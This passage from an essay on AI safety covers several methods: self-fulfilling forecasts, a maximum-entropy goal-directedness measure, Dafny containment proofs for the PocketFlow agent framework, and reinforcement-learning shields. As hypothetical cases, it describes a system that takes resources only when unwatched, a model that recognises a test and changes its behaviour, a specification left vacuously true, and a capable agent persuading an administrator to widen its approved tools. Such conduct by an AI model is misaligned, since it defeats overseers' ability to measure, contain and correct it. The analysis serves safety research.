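One objection is that predictions can affect what they predict. Suppose depositors read an AI's forecasts about their bank. If it announces a 10% chance of failure, they stay calm and the chance is 10%. If it announces 99%, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance is 99%. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the average penalty under the usual logarithmic score is 0.47 bits for the first and 0.08 bits for the second, so training on accuracy favours the forecast that causes the run. Stuart Armstrong's remedy is to score the predictor only on forecasts that nobody reads. This removes the incentive but leaves far fewer cases to train on, and the forecasts that people read may still cause a run.

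A user can also turn a predictor into an agent with a few lines of code. The user asks how likely each available action is to achieve some goal, takes the action with the highest probability, and repeats. This is argmax with the predictor as its scoring function. Whether the system lacks goals therefore depends on how people deploy it as well as on the model. Bengio and colleagues' guardrail is the better use, since it only blocks actions. But it needs accurate probabilities from a large neural network, so it faces all the difficulties of proving things about trained models.

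### Can anyone measure goal-directedness well enough to limit it?

A law against goal-directed AI needs a test. The most developed candidate is the numerical measure from *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, which Matt MacDermott and colleagues call maximum entropy goal-directedness. For a single choice among n actions and a utility function U, it compares the system with a family of imaginary agents that pick action a with probability proportional to

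e^(βU(a)).

With β = 0 the choice is uniformly random, and as β grows the agent more and more reliably picks the best action. If π_β(a) is this agent's probability of picking a, the score is

max over β of E[log₂ π_β(a) − log₂(1/n)],

where the average is over what the real system does. For the mouse that goes to the cheese four times in five, the best β gives the cheese a probability of 0.8, and the score of 0.28 bits is 0.8 × log₂ 1.6 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.4.

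This measure has three weaknesses as a legal test. First, somebody has to choose the utility function U. Second, if any U is allowed, every predictable system gets the maximum score, because a program that always prints "7" perfectly maximises a utility function that rewards printing "7". Third, restricting U to functions of particular outcomes, such as the system's bank balance, avoids this problem but misses goals that nobody listed.

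A high score for goal-directedness isn't necessarily a sign of danger. A good chess program is extremely goal-directed about winning, so a flat limit on the score would ban it.

Averages can also hide rare behaviour. Suppose a system faces 1,000 choices that each offer it the same small gain in resources. It tosses a coin for 999 of them and deliberately takes the gain in the one case when nobody is watching. Its expected score is less than a thousandth of a bit, out of a possible 1,000 bits. The score would be a full bit under a utility function that counts only the unwatched choice, but a regulator who already knows which choice matters has little need for the measure.

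The measure is still useful for research, for example to track how a tendency grows during training. A program could compute the score exactly for a small system in a finite environment, and a proof assistant could check the result. For a large model in the open world, the score can only be estimated from a sample of situations, and a model that recognises the test can change its behaviour. A rule about which actions the system can take is much easier to enforce than a limit on this score.

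### Proving that a limit holds

Rules about actions are also much easier to prove. Moon and Varshney (2026) proved such a rule for PocketFlow, a small agent framework, in *Containment Verification*. An agent framework is software that turns a language model's decisions into actions, such as reading a file or calling a tool.

The proof, in Dafny, treats the model as a procedure with no body that may return any action of the permitted type. It therefore holds for a helpful model, a hostile one and a random number generator alike. PocketFlow's interface has four kinds of action, and the theorem establishes three limits for every possible sequence of them:

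- the agent reads only files inside its workspace;
- it calls only tools on an approved list;
- it stops after a set number of steps.

The framework ignores any other request from the model and continues. Dafny checks that the limits hold at the start and that every action preserves them. A second part of the proof shows that every step of a more detailed model of the framework matches a step of the simple specification. Each path through a workflow took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds to verify. Language models wrote the specifications and proofs, using 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens per run.

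The guarantee holds only if every effect the agent can have goes through the verified interface. Moon and Varshney assume this condition, which they call effect exclusivity. A bug in the Python runtime or the operating system could let the agent bypass the interface, so they recommend also running the framework inside an ordinary sandbox. The trusted base also includes the Dafny compiler and the small piece of code that converts the model's text into typed actions.

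The theorem's usefulness depends on how narrow the interface is. If one of the approved tools runs any command the model writes, the agent can do almost anything and still comply. The theorem also does not cover the content of the agent's actions, so an agent with an approved email tool can send a convincing lie. Moon and Varshney leave deception and manipulation to other methods.

A specification can also fail by making its safety property trivially true. In some runs, the language model that wrote the specification could also see the code. Its template had no field for what one of the workflows did, so the model left the nearest field empty. The safety property was then true because it applied to an empty list, and it passed all three checks meant to catch weak specifications.

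#### Shields

Reinforcement learning researchers use a similar device called a shield, which Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues developed in 2017. A shield sits between the learner and its environment and replaces any action that could lead to a forbidden state. Unlike PocketFlow's limits, a shield needs a model of how actions affect the environment.

Suppose a robot has a battery of 10 units, uses one unit per metre, and must never run flat away from its charger. The shield allows a move only if, afterwards,

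charge left ≥ distance to the charger.

The robot's charge must be at least its distance in metres from the charger. This is true at the charger, where the charge is 10 and the distance 0. Moving a metre towards the charger lowers both by 1, so the condition stays true and the shield always has a safe move available. The robot can go out 5 metres before it has to turn round. The proof doesn't depend on what the robot is learning, so it would cover even a learner rewarded for draining the battery.

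If the way back crosses a wet carpet, where the robot uses two units of charge per metre, it stops halfway home. The designer can allow for this by requiring enough charge for two units per metre all the way back. The shield then turns the robot round after 3 metres, even on a bare floor, which cuts its range by two fifths.

### What each kind of proof assumes and gives up

| Proof | What it guarantees | What it assumes | What the system gives up |
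|---|---|---|---|
| Verified planner | The policy is nearly the best possible | The objective and the world model are both right | Nothing, if the problem is small enough to solve |
| Quantiliser | Expected harm is at most 1/q times the base rate | The base distribution is safe, and hidden benefits don't offset hidden harms | Plans far better than the trusted source would produce |
| Shield | The system never enters a forbidden state | The list of forbidden states is complete, and the model covers the worst case | Safe plans that the model can't distinguish from unsafe ones |
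| PocketFlow | The framework performs no action outside the policy | Every effect goes through the interface, and the policy is right | Every useful action that isn't on the list |

A proof of optimality is commercially appealing because it gives up no capability, but a system proven optimal will act on any mistake in its objective. The other three proofs hold whatever the objective is. They need a description of what is acceptable, which is usually much easier to write than a description of everything people want. PocketFlow's policy lists what is allowed, so it also blocks actions that nobody thought to forbid. It doesn't need a model of the world because it doesn't guarantee anything about what happens after a permitted action.

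These limits also help regulators, because an inspector can check them without deciding whether the model has goals. The inspector reads a list of permitted tools and checks a proof that the software enforces it. Verification then serves to enforce limits on AI agents, whereas in the original argument it was meant to replace them. Competition remains a legal problem, since a company whose agents are permitted more actions will probably have the more useful product.

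The two kinds of proof can also be combined, with one for a shield and one for a planner that could search for the best policy the shield allows. But the planner makes errors in the shield's model more likely to matter, because it will choose any high-scoring route that the model wrongly classifies as safe, such as one across the wet carpet.

Moon and Varshney argue that their guarantee doesn't weaken as models become more capable. The theorem does hold at any level of capability, because it covers every possible sequence of actions, but a more capable model can do more harm within what the theorem permits. A weak model with access to an approved email tool may send clumsy spam, while a much stronger one might use it to persuade an administrator to add a tool to the approved list.
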